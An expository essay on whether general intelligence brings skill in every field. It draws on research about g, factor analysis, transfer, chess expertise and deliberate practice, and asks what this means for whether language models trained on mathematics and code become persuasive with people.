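# Does General Intelligence Bring Skill in Every Field? Evidence from People and AI

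## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

General intelligence is the idea that one mental capacity helps with tasks of every kind, so that whatever makes someone quick at algebra also helps them learn a language or run a business. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for more than a century. Now that AI models hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, researchers ask whether the models have something like it too, although some doubt that any mind can be general. AI has improved very fast at mathematics and programming, and people who study it disagree about whether the same progress will make it good at persuading, bargaining with and deceiving people.

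Some writers think an AI would need a huge amount of practice on people before it could persuade them well. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learns about people mostly by reading what they wrote. That may teach it to predict what people will say or want but, on this view, not how to change a particular person's mind, because the model rarely gets to try something on someone and see the result. To supply that experience, a developer would have to hire great numbers of people to argue with the model, which is expensive, or find a cheaper substitute, such as letting models practise on one another. But a model that has learned to win over other models may have learned little about humans. So AI could become superb at science and stay mediocre at social skills for a long time.

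Their opponents think that enough general intelligence would make up for the missing practice. A clever enough newcomer could work out what the other person cares about and find the fact that bears on their doubts. Some add that persuasion may not take much social skill if the persuader knows more. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports an experiment in which leading AI models out-persuaded well-prepared human experts. But this result doesn't show whether the models' skill came from general intelligence or from having read more arguments than any person could.

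### Three questions that get run together

The dispute is hard to settle partly because both sides switch between three questions. Do people (or AI models) who are good at one thing tend to be good at others? Does learning one thing make someone better at another? And how much can greater ability improve performance on a given task?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds, and from this pattern psychologists infer a general ability, or *g*. If the pattern extends to bargaining, a brilliant mathematician who has never negotiated is more likely to bargain well when buying a house than a randomly chosen person who has also never negotiated.

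Whatever makes her promising at both mathematics and bargaining could have been there before she studied either, so her promise at both doesn't show that mathematics taught her to bargain. Ten more years of number theory might not change her bargaining at all.

For the house, suppose she would pay at most $500,000 and the seller would accept anything from $480,000 up. The best negotiator in the world, in her place, could buy it for $20,000 less than the worst one who still closes the deal. Greater ability can't save her more than that unless it also lets her change what the seller will accept.

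The answers can also differ in the other direction, because learning can carry over from one subject to another without changing how pupils rank. If every pupil in a class takes the same logic course and it helps them all equally with computer programming, their ranking in programming will be the same as it would have been without the course.

The argument from scarce data is that training on text and mathematics will not carry over to influencing people. Clever people are often persuasive, but they have also practised on other people all their lives, so their skill doesn't refute the argument. Refuting it would require cases where skill at persuasion appeared without such practice, or where the practice was easier to get than the argument assumes.

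A separate disagreement concerns headroom, which is how far performance at a task could rise above that of the best humans. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, because two careful children draw every game and no machine could do better than draw against them. Chess has plenty, since programs now beat every grandmaster. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real-world tasks are like chess in this way. They think machines pull far ahead at chess because humans are slow, and that speed seldom matters as much elsewhere. They also argue that outcomes in many fields are partly random, which leaves an "irreducible error" that no amount of ability removes, and that trained people already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans in two such fields, forecasting geopolitical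 events and persuading people to act against their own interest.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, lists these predictions among those that events have falsified or soon will. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor object that participants lost nothing by giving in to the AI in some experiments and little in others, such as a £20 bonus that went to charity. A model could do very well on tests like these and still be no better than a human con artist at talking someone out of their savings. The headroom above human performance may well differ between the two tasks, so a result for one does not settle the question for the other.

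### Ability, skill, expertise and transfer

The evidence is easier to follow if we distinguish "ability" from "skill", which people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. An ability is a capacity that affects how well someone does across a broad class of tasks, including tasks that are new to them. A skill is something a person has learned to do, such as drafting a contract or reading an opponent at poker. Expertise is reliably superior performance in one field, acquired through experience in it. The performance must be reliable because anyone can strike one lucky bargain. A long career with an impressive job title doesn't prove superior performance either.

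Transfer is improvement on one task caused by training on another. Researchers call it near if the tasks are alike and far if they are not. Learning to drive a car makes it easier to drive a van, which is near transfer. A school that teaches chess in the hope of better marks in mathematics is counting on far transfer.

These terms fit people better than they fit AI. Two piano beginners differ in ability before their first lesson. A language model can do nothing useful before training, so any general ability it has comes from training. It is therefore harder to tell whether two strengths go together in models because both depend on a general ability or because developers trained for each.

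### Correlation and variance explained

Most of the evidence about people consists of correlations, and a small invented example shows how they work. Five people take a mathematics test and a bargaining exercise, each scored out of 100. The average on both is 50.

| Person | Mathematics | Bargaining | Mathematics, in standard deviations from average | Bargaining, in standard deviations from average | Product |
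|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 35 | 45 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 45 | 35 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| Chloe | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 55 | 65 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Eve | 65 | 55 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. In mathematics, the five people's scores differ from the average by −15, −5, 0, 5 and 15. The average of the squares of these differences, called the variance, is 100. The standard deviation is its square root, 10. The bargaining scores are the same five numbers in a different order, so their standard deviation is also 10.

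To calculate the correlation, we express each score in standard deviations from the average, multiply each person's two scores together, and average the products. The five products add up to 3, so the correlation is 3/5, or 0.6. A correlation of 1 would mean that bargaining and mathematics scores had a perfect straight-line relation and rose together, −1 that they had a perfect straight-line relation but one fell as the other rose, and 0 that they had no straight-line relation.

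We can guess the bargaining scores from the mathematics scores. With a correlation of 0.6, the best straight-line guess places each person 0.6 times as far from the average in bargaining as in mathematics. That gives 41 for Ana, 47 for Ben, 50 for Chloe, 53 for Dev and 59 for Eve. These guesses miss by 4, 12, 0, 12 and 4 points. The squared misses average 64, whereas guessing 50 for everyone would have given 100. Using the mathematics scores removes 36% of the variance, and 0.36 is 0.6 squared. This is what researchers mean when they write that one measure "explains" 36% of the variance in another.

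The same finding can look large or modest depending on which number a writer quotes. Psychologists would generally regard 0.6 as a strong correlation, yet the typical miss has only shrunk from 10 points to 8 (the square root of 64). The word "explains" can also mislead. The 36% figure describes differences between the people in one group. It does not identify what caused those differences or mean that 36% of anyone's bargaining skill consists of mathematics.

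Correlations matter most for a question about exceptional people, because two talents can be correlated even if the very best people at one are only decent at the other. Suppose the house-buying mathematician is three standard deviations above average in mathematics, which on a bell curve puts her ahead of all but about one person in 740. Suppose also, for illustration, that mathematics and bargaining correlate at 0.3. The best guess is then that she is 0.9 standard deviations above average in bargaining, ahead of roughly four people in five, and the chance that she bargains worse than the average person is about one in six.

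### How developers make and score language models

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, the first stage of training, it repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text, and the training program adjusts the numbers after each prediction to reduce the error, as Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. After pre-training, the model only continues whatever text it receives, as Barolo (2026) points out in *From Tokens To Agents*. Further training, called post-training, shapes the model's skills and behaviour and teaches it to follow instructions. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a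 reward signal strengthens whatever led to the better ones.

The source of the reward matters a good deal for the dispute about practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward. This trains a model on human reactions, though indirectly, and it can be powerful. Türkoğlu recounts an early test at OpenAI in which people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. The extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3. Pleasing a rater is different from changing their mind, but the result suggests that targeted training can matter more than size when people judge the answers.

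In mathematics and programming, developers can do without the raters. A program checks whether the answer is right or the code runs, so the model can practise millions of times at little cost. According to Türkoğlu, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero raised its score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9% during such training. Its makers described tasks without reliable evaluation as an open challenge. Persuasion seems to be one of those tasks, because someone who types "you've convinced me" may only be polite, or may have changed back by the following week.

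Still, the claim that models get no practice on people is too strong. OpenAI states that it may train on people's conversations with ChatGPT, depending on their privacy settings, and Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, lists user data among the training material for Claude Opus 5.5. Researchers can also gather data on persuasion directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 people each talked with one of 19 models. One aim was to measure how much targeted post-training makes a model more persuasive. The scarcity argument still supports a weaker claim, that good data on persuasion is expensive to collect. Ordinary chats seldom record whether anyone changed their mind, and experiments that do record it need thousands of participants.

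Developers measure the results of training with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way. It is a sample, because nobody can test a model on everything it might meet. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets two conditions for treating a high score as a sign of wider ability. The model must not have trained on the test material, and it must have learned the concepts the test is meant to measure rather than a shortcut to the right answers. Outsiders often cannot check the first condition, because developers disclose little about their training data.

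A single model's scores can vary widely. In the tables accompanying OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls AI capabilities "jagged" because models excel at difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. But two scores from different benchmarks do not establish jaggedness on their own, since each also depends on how hard the questions are. The 41.4% was the best AutomationBench result of any model in OpenAI's comparison.

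Comparing several models on the same two tests is safer. In OpenAI's tables, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores higher than its Claude Opus 5 on FrontierMath (87.8% to 73.2%) but lower on AutomationBench (17.4% to 26.9%). GPT-6 Astra scores higher than both on both tests. The tables include no test of persuasion or negotiation.

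## Why do people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others?

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared how schoolchildren ranked on very different measures. His best data came from 22 boys at a preparatory school. He had their examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics, a ranking of their musical talent, and his own measurements of the smallest difference in pitch each boy could hear. All the correlations were positive, ranging from 0.40 between musical talent and pitch to 0.83 between classics and French. Musical talent correlated more strongly with mathematics (0.51) than with the ability to hear differences in pitch.

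Spearman concluded that all these activities drew on a "common fundamental Function". He did not mean that every clever boy was musical, and he noted that the best musician in the school was far from the top in his studies.

Some of Spearman's claims went too far. Among 24 village children, tests of hearing, sight and judging weights had an average correlation of 0.38 with ratings of intelligence. He then corrected for measurement error, which weakens correlations, and one version of the correction gave a correlation slightly above 1, which is impossible. He concluded that whatever the senses had in common was identical to general intelligence. Later researchers found that very simple tasks hardly ever correlate above 0.3 with IQ, the overall score on an intelligence test (Kovacs and Conway, 2016, *Process Overlap Theory*).

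Kovacs and Conway write that hundreds of studies have found positive correlations between scores on different mental tests, and that this may be the most replicated result in psychology. Psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold. For example, someone who knows more words than average will probably also be better than average at picturing how an object looks from another side, although the two tasks seem to have little in common.

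### How factor analysis finds a general factor

Factor analysis is a statistical method that summarises many correlations with a few unobserved variables, called factors. A test's loading is its correlation with a factor. Suppose four tests share only one factor, with loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for pattern puzzles and 0.5 for memory.

If someone scores one standard deviation above average in vocabulary, the best guess is that they are 0.8 standard deviations above average on the factor. Their arithmetic score should then be 0.7 times that, or 0.56 standard deviations above average. So the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic is 0.56, the product of their loadings. The other correlations can be calculated the same way.

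| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | | |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Researchers have to work in the opposite direction, because they can observe the correlations but not the factor. They can multiply vocabulary's correlation with arithmetic by its correlation with puzzles (0.56 × 0.48), then divide by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles (0.42). The result, 0.64, is the square of vocabulary's loading, which is the share of the variance in vocabulary scores that the factor explains. For the other tests the shares are 49%, 36% and 25%, and the average of all four is 43.5%, which is realistic. Kovacs and Conway give 40% or 50% as the usual figure for a varied set of tests, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives a range of 40–60%.

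We can also use the correlations to check whether one factor is enough. There are three ways to split four tests into two pairs. If a single factor explains the correlations, multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other gives the same product for every split, which here is 0.168. For Spearman's four school subjects, the products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are fairly close for a group of 22 boys.

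Kovacs and Conway point out that whenever all the correlations between a set of tests are positive, factor analysis can extract a general factor from them. This follows from algebra, so finding a general factor is not a further discovery beyond the positive manifold. The factor summarizes the correlations but doesn't explain why they exist.

### One ability or several?

A single factor can't explain all the correlations in a larger set of tests. Vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate with each other more strongly than their loadings on *g* would imply, and so do different tests of spatial ability. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that intelligence consists of separate "primary mental abilities" with no general factor above them. But these abilities turned out to correlate positively with one another, just as the tests had, and psychologists again used a general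 factor to account for the correlations.

John Carroll's 1993 survey of the factor-analytic studies combined both views in a three-level hierarchy, with narrow, specialised abilities at the bottom, broader ones in the middle, and *g* at the top (Floyd, 2013). The broad abilities include fluid ability, which is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on prior knowledge, and crystallised ability, which is the capacity to use knowledge and skills already acquired.

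Fluid ability is so close to *g* that researchers struggle to separate them. Kovacs and Conway cite a review of 14 studies in which the correlation between the two was never below 0.93. Yet vocabulary tests, which measure knowledge, often have higher loadings on *g* than reasoning puzzles do. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues suggest in *More than "just 1 g"?* (2026) that any one puzzle captures only part of fluid ability, whereas a person's vocabulary depends on the quality of the many mental processes that helped them learn it.

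A general factor would be of limited interest if every set of tests produced a different one. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues checked this in *Just one g* (2004) with 436 adults, mostly twins who had grown up apart, who took 42 tests from three batteries designed by different researchers. They extracted *g* from each battery separately, and the three versions correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reports a replication with five batteries. These correlations are between estimated factors, which exclude measurement error and whatever is peculiar to single tests, so people's actual scores would agree less closely.

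Johnson and colleagues also stress how much *g* leaves out. It accounts for perhaps half of the variation in mental ability. The rest isn't just noise, because different test batteries measure some of the same differences in, for example, memory span or skill with numbers.

Howard Gardner, another American psychologist, made a more radical version of Thurstone's objection in 1983. His theory of multiple intelligences treats musical and interpersonal intelligence, among others, as independent of the abilities that schools test. Part of his evidence was that a brain injury can destroy one ability and spare the rest. But abilities can be separate in the brain and still correlate across people. Similarly, an accident can cripple someone's left leg without harming the right, yet people with long left legs have long right legs. Spearman's results are also evidence against Gardner's theory, because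 the boys who were better musicians also tended to be better at French (a correlation of 0.57).

This reply is weaker for interpersonal intelligence, because the standard batteries barely test it. Johnson and colleagues left out a test of social perception when they shortened one of their three batteries. Even if all three measure the same *g*, that doesn't show that skill with people depends on it.

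### Four explanations of *g*

Spearman came to think of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen, one of its leading defenders later in the century, proposed that it reflects the speed of mental operations. On views like these, people differ in a single property that affects every test, so someone who has more of it tends to do better on all of them. Jensen denied that *g* was itself a mental process, like memory or learning. In this respect it resembles the speed of a computer's processor, which affects every program but is not itself a program.

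Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that a general factor could appear without any general capacity. For example, the mind might contain 100 independent elements, each stronger in some people than in others, and a test score might be the sum of the elements the test uses. If one test uses 60 elements picked at random and another uses 50, about half of the first test's elements will also be in the second, so the two share about 30. If each element has a variance of 1, the variances of the two scores are 60 and 50, and only the 30 shared elements make the scores rise and fall together. The correlation is 30 divided by the square root of 60 × 50, or about 0.55.

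Thomson's model can reproduce the table of correlations above. Tests that use 64, 49, 36 and 25 of the 100 elements will, on average, have exactly the correlations that loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 produce. Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson only restated Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. That seems fair as mathematics, but for psychology it matters whether high scorers have more of one thing or just happen to have many strong elements.

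In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help one another grow. They call this mutualism and compare a mind to a lake. If lakes with cleaner water also had more kinds of fish and plants, biologists could explain this without a single "lake factor", because the parts of an ecosystem can support one another. Similarly, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make the child's memory more efficient.

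To check that this could work, van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. Each ability grew towards its own limit, and a person's 16 limits were independent of one another. When the abilities grew separately, their final levels were uncorrelated. In a second version, every ability gave every other a small boost, so that each settled at its own limit plus 5% of the combined level of the other fifteen. With a typical limit of 3, abilities settle at about 12, since 3 + 0.05 × 15 × 12 = 12. In this version the abilities correlated at about 0.5, and one general factor fitted the scores well. A third version, with correlated limits and no boosts, gave much the same result.

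A simulated person whose limits happened to be slightly high on average ended up better at nearly everything. One person might do so because of an exceptional memory, another because of a gift for language. Two people with the same *g* may therefore share no particular strength.

Kovacs and Conway offer a fourth account, called process overlap theory. Like Thomson, they think that tests share processes, but they don't think the sharing is random. Nearly every difficult test requires processes called executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and resisting an obvious wrong answer. In one of their examples, the test-taker must continue the series 2, 4, 8 with 9, 12, 14 or 20. The obvious answer, 16, isn't an option. To find 14 (the gaps are 2, 4 and 6), the test-taker has to suppress the idea of doubling and look for another rule. Verbal and spatial puzzles can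 require the same self-control, along with processes specific to verbal or spatial tests.

In this model, the chance of solving a problem is the product of the chances of clearing each hurdle, so being good with words cannot make up for losing track of the task. Suppose someone clears the verbal hurdle 90% of the time and the spatial one 50% of the time. If they also clear the executive hurdle, which includes keeping track of the task, 90% of the time, they will solve 81% of verbal problems and 45% of spatial ones. If they clear it only 30% of the time, they will solve 27% and 15%. The executive weakness lowers both scores and shrinks the gap between them from 36 percentage points to 12, so their talent for words hardly shows.

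In the single-capacity view, *g* causes people's scores, whereas in the other three it results from them, a distinction that *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* sets out. Kovacs and Conway compare *g* to socioeconomic status, which summarises things like income and education without producing them. Such an index can still predict how well someone will do at school or work, so the fact that *g* predicts these things doesn't show that it is a cause.

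### What evidence tells the explanations apart?

More correlations between test scores won't do much to show whether Spearman's or Thomson's account is right. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived Thomson's account in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, and *Measuring mental capacity*, which compares it with Spearman's, concludes that the two are statistically indistinguishable. Agreement between test batteries doesn't settle the matter either, since it would also occur if Thomson were right. If each test used a random half of his 100 elements, total scores on a battery of 14 tests and another of 17 would correlate at about 0.94, because each battery would use almost every element several times.

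Researchers have not yet found a single property of the brain that corresponds to *g*, though they should eventually be able to if one exists. One promising candidate, the condition of the brain's white matter (the fibres that connect its regions), explains only about 10% of the variance in *g*, according to Kovacs and Conway. Rising test scores are also hard to reconcile with the idea that *g* is a single property. Scores on some reasoning tests have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic gained only 2 or 3 points in half a century. A rise in one general capacity should have lifted them all. Some defenders of *g* reply that the gains are unrelated to it, but others dispute this.

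Brain injuries can ruin spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, or the reverse. This suggests that people don't use a single ability for both, but it doesn't rule out a property that all parts of the brain share, such as speed. It is also evidence against Thomson's theory, because if tests draw on elements at random from the whole mind, an injury should do some harm to performance on all of them. Process overlap theory explains the injuries better, since it includes both specialised and shared processes. Kovacs and Conway cite a study in which damage to certain frontal and parietal regions lowered fluid IQ by 6.5 points for every point lost to equal damage elsewhere. Scans show that some of these regions are active during both verbal and spatial tasks.

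Experiments on attention also support their theory. In one set of studies, people with low fluid ability understood an instruction and could repeat it correctly afterwards, but didn't follow it during the task. When the experimenters pointed out each error as it happened, the same people performed normally. Longer instructions made such lapses more common even though the task was no harder. Tests of working memory, in which people remember things while doing something else, correlate with IQ at up to 0.8, far more than very simple tasks usually do.

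The theory also predicts that *g* should explain more of the differences among people of low ability, who more often fail because of limited executive abilities, than among people of high ability. Many studies have found this pattern, but Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, found only weak signs of it in British twins tested at 7, 9 and 10. The difference was in the predicted direction at every age but mostly too small to rule out chance. If the prediction is right for adults, a person's brilliance in one field is a poorer guide to their other talents than correlations from the whole population suggest.

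The best evidence for mutualism comes from following people as they grow up. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this pattern, unlike the rival accounts the researchers tested. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to learn more words, so another factor, such as good schooling, might have driven both gains. Mutualism also fits an old finding that test performance before the age of three barely correlates with performance at 18, although tests for toddlers may measure different things.

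On balance, the evidence favours several causes over a single capacity. These causes are compatible with one another, and Kovacs and Conway's own model allows for both mutualism and properties of the whole brain. Only mutualism implies that improving one ability can improve others, at least while a person is still developing. But evidence about vocabulary and reasoning falls far short of showing that getting better at mathematics would make anyone better at bargaining.

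### Would a different kind of mind have *g*?

Strictly speaking, no single mind has *g*, because *g* summarises differences between minds. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have mental abilities but no *g*. So to look for *g* in an unfamiliar kind of mind, we have to ask whether individuals that are better at one task tend to be better at others. There is evidence that this is true of mice, but their brains are similar enough to ours that any of the four explanations could account for it. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports a general factor in language models' test scores too, but its causes may be different.

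If *g* comes from one property, such as processing speed, any mind that depends on that property, whatever its design, should do better at everything when it has more of it. On Thomson's account, skill at one task comes with skill at another when both use the same parts. A machine with a separate program for each task could therefore be very good at one and bad at the rest.

Under mutualism, how a mind's strengths relate to each other depends on how it developed. If learning to reason never helped it learn words, its strengths could be unrelated. When van der Maas and colleagues set strong links within groups of abilities and weak links between groups, they got a hierarchy like Carroll's. They note that weakening the links between groups further would lead to something like Gardner's independent intelligences.

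According to process overlap theory, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others because different tests share bottlenecks. Losing track of a goal, for example, holds people back on many kinds of test. If a mind never lost track of its goal, its particular strengths and weaknesses would stand out more, though it might have some other general weakness that people don't have.

Human test scores cannot show how important something is if everyone has it. Kovacs and Conway give the example of a puzzle that depends on the colours of some triangles. Someone completely colour-blind would have to guess between three of the answers. Yet differences in colour vision explain almost none of the differences in scores, because most people see the colours well enough. Practice at dealing with people, which nearly everyone has had, could likewise be essential to persuasion without being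 reflected in *g*.

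## What do experts have that beginners lack?

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how far ahead chess masters and weaker players think. Both considered about the same number of moves, but the weaker players spent more of their time on bad ones. De Groot also showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically placed 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces correctly, and weaker players did much worse.

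Chess masters' skill does not seem to come from better memory in general. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner on real positions and on boards with the same pieces scattered at random. After seeing a real middle-game position, with about 25 pieces, for five seconds, the master placed an average of 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. On the scattered boards, all three placed only two or three correctly, and the master did slightly worse than the beginner. A better memory for everything should have helped the master on both kinds of board.

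### Chunks

Chase and Simon proposed that players remember a position in chunks, familiar groups that memory can treat as single items. Someone who knows the abbreviations can remember the letters F B I U S A N A T O as three items instead of ten. Short-term memory, which holds what a person is keeping in mind at the moment, has room for only a few items. If a master has room for five and remembers 20 pieces, each item must stand for about four pieces.

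They found where each chunk began and ended by timing how players placed the pieces. When players copied a position that stayed in view, they glanced at it, put down a few pieces, and glanced again. Pieces placed after the same glance usually followed each other within two seconds. Players who worked from memory also placed pieces in bursts, and the pieces in a burst tended to be related in the same ways as those placed after a single glance, for example by defending each other. The master's first burst averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three very common kinds, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king with its defenders.

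A master also knows what to do about a familiar pattern, which is why good moves come to mind so quickly. *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* estimates that a master's memory holds about 50,000 chunks. This knowledge is surprisingly specific. Players remember a position less well when it is mirrored, which suggests that they learn each pattern for a particular part of the board. Chase and Simon's master complained that some of the test positions looked "unreasonable", and he did better on positions from a book of puzzles taken from master games.

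*Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) reviews similar findings about bridge players, electronics technicians and programmers. Very experienced programmers recalled 18 lines of a real program but only six when the lines were in a random order. Another experiment tested people who had learned both go and gomoku, which use the same board and stones but have different aims. They saw the same arrangement twice, disguised the second time by rotating it and swapping the colours. When they thought it came from go, they recalled the patterns that matter in go almost twice as well as those that matter in gomoku, and the reverse happened when they thought it came from gomoku.

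Experts keep some of their memory advantage when the material is random, although many textbooks have stated that they lose it all. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments. In all but Chase and Simon's, the strongest players remembered more of the random boards than the weakest. The advantage is small, at roughly one extra piece for every 400 points of chess rating, compared with about five on real positions. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found a correlation of 0.41 between expertise and memory for random material across several fields. It fell to 0.29 when they allowed for unpublished studies with weaker results.

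Gobet and Simon think this small advantage is more likely to come from knowing more patterns than from having a slightly better memory in general. A random board may contain a few familiar patterns by accident, and masters would spot more of them. A computer program that had learned chunks from real games showed the same small advantage. The few studies that tested chess players' memory for material unrelated to chess mostly found nothing unusual.

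### How a student learned to remember 82 digits

Chase and Simon found that the master's chunks were larger than the beginner's, as they expected, but he also recalled more of them, nearly eight to the beginner's five. They couldn't fully explain where he kept the extra chunks if his short-term memory was no better than anyone else's.

Chase found a likely answer when he and Anders Ericsson trained a student, known as SF, to remember digits. They read him random digits at one per second, and he repeated them in order. If he got a list right, the next was one digit longer, and if he made a mistake, it was one digit shorter. SF began with an ordinary span of seven digits. On the fourth day, at eight or nine digits, he told them he had reached his limit. On the fifth he got past ten, and after two years and 264 sessions his record was 82.

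SF was a very good long-distance runner, and he had started to turn the digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Some groups, such as 893, can't be times, so he later turned those into ages (89.3 years, a "very old man"). Before he began using ages, Chase and Ericsson tested whether the running times explained his memory by giving him lists that he could not convert into times. His digit span fell by about 20%. When every group in a list could be a running time, it rose by more than 25%.

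But running times alone would not have got SF to 82 digits. Chase and Ericsson (1979) point out in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* that someone who can hold seven items, each a four-digit time, should get stuck at 28 digits. SF also invented what they call a retrieval structure, a set of places in long-term memory where he could put things and find them again. Before each list, he decided how to divide it into groups of three or four digits and how to combine these into larger groups. To recall the list, he went through the places in order, and each reminded him of the running time he had put there. People who memorise a shopping list by imagining each item in a different room of their house use the same method.

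Another student had a code but no such plan. She turned digits into dates and times of day, so that 9365342 became 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m. She improved as fast as SF at first, then got stuck at about 18 digits, or four groups, and gave up after about 100 hours. A second runner, who learned SF's whole system from the researchers, reached 68 digits. These are only three people, but the comparison suggests that both the code and the plan mattered.

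Chase and Ericsson also tested where SF stored the digits. When he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before recalling a list, he forgot only the last few digits, so the rest can't have been in short-term memory. After an hour's session, he could still recall nearly all the groups he had heard, though not their order. According to Delaney (2018), this work changed how psychologists saw long-term memory for recent events, which they had considered slow and unreliable.

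SF's memory seemed extraordinary when he was tested on digits, but his short-term memory had not improved at all. After he had practiced for three months, the researchers switched from digits to letters, and his span dropped to about six consonants.

In 1995 Ericsson and Walter Kintsch built these findings into a theory of long-term working memory. In Gobet's summary, experts quickly store the information they are working with in long-term memory, either in retrieval structures like SF's or by connecting it to patterns they already know. A doctor who suspects a particular illness can remember later symptoms by how well they fit it. An experienced negotiator might keep track of twenty contract clauses in the same way, while a novice forgets what the other side conceded an hour ago. If Kovacs and Conway are right that limits on working memory hold people back on many kinds of mental test, expertise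 lets people get round one of those limits, but only within a single field.

### Does practice explain who becomes an expert?

In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) argued that much of what people take for talent results from at least ten years of intense practice. They thought inherited differences had little direct effect, apart from height and body size in some sports, although temperament might influence how much someone practises.

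Deliberate practice consists of activities designed to improve a person's current performance. The learner works on a task of suitable difficulty, finds out at once how well it went, and tries again, ideally under a teacher who can diagnose mistakes. At work, by contrast, people rely on methods they trust, and mistakes have consequences. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face 5 to 15 pitches, of which only one or two test a particular weakness. In three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher, the batter can face several hundred pitches.

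This would explain why people can do a job for years and still be much worse at it than they could be. Ericsson and colleagues cite a study of typesetters with about ten years' experience who were offered a bonus for better work. Their performance improved by 58% to 97% within 20 weeks.

Their own best-known evidence came from 30 violin students in Berlin. Professors considered ten of them possible international soloists, ten were good students from the same department, and ten were training to be music teachers. All estimated how much they had practised alone in each year of their lives. In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland. This time the interviewers didn't know which group each violinist belonged to, in case knowing affected the answers.

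| Average hours of practice alone by age 18 | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In both studies the less accomplished violinists had practised far less than the others. But in Cleveland the best violinists had on average practised somewhat less than the good ones, although the difference could easily be due to chance. One of the best had practised only 3,978 hours by age 18, less than the average for the less accomplished group. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Ericsson and colleagues that someone who has practised less cannot catch up with the best, provided the best keep practising as much as they can.

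*Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 157 results from 88 studies of more than 11,000 people. Practice explained 26% of the variance in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. These figures concern differences between people, so they don't show that practice is unimportant for improving.

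In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) replied that most of what the analysis counted as practice was not deliberate practice. One of the studies counted the hours that nursing students spent at lectures and seminars. In another, international athletes had received eight times as many hours of individual coaching as state-level athletes, but the state-level athletes had spent nearly twice as many hours watching their sport on television. The analysis combined all these hours. When Ericsson and Harwell kept only the studies that met their criteria, practice explained 29% of the variance in performance, or 61% after a correction for measurement error.

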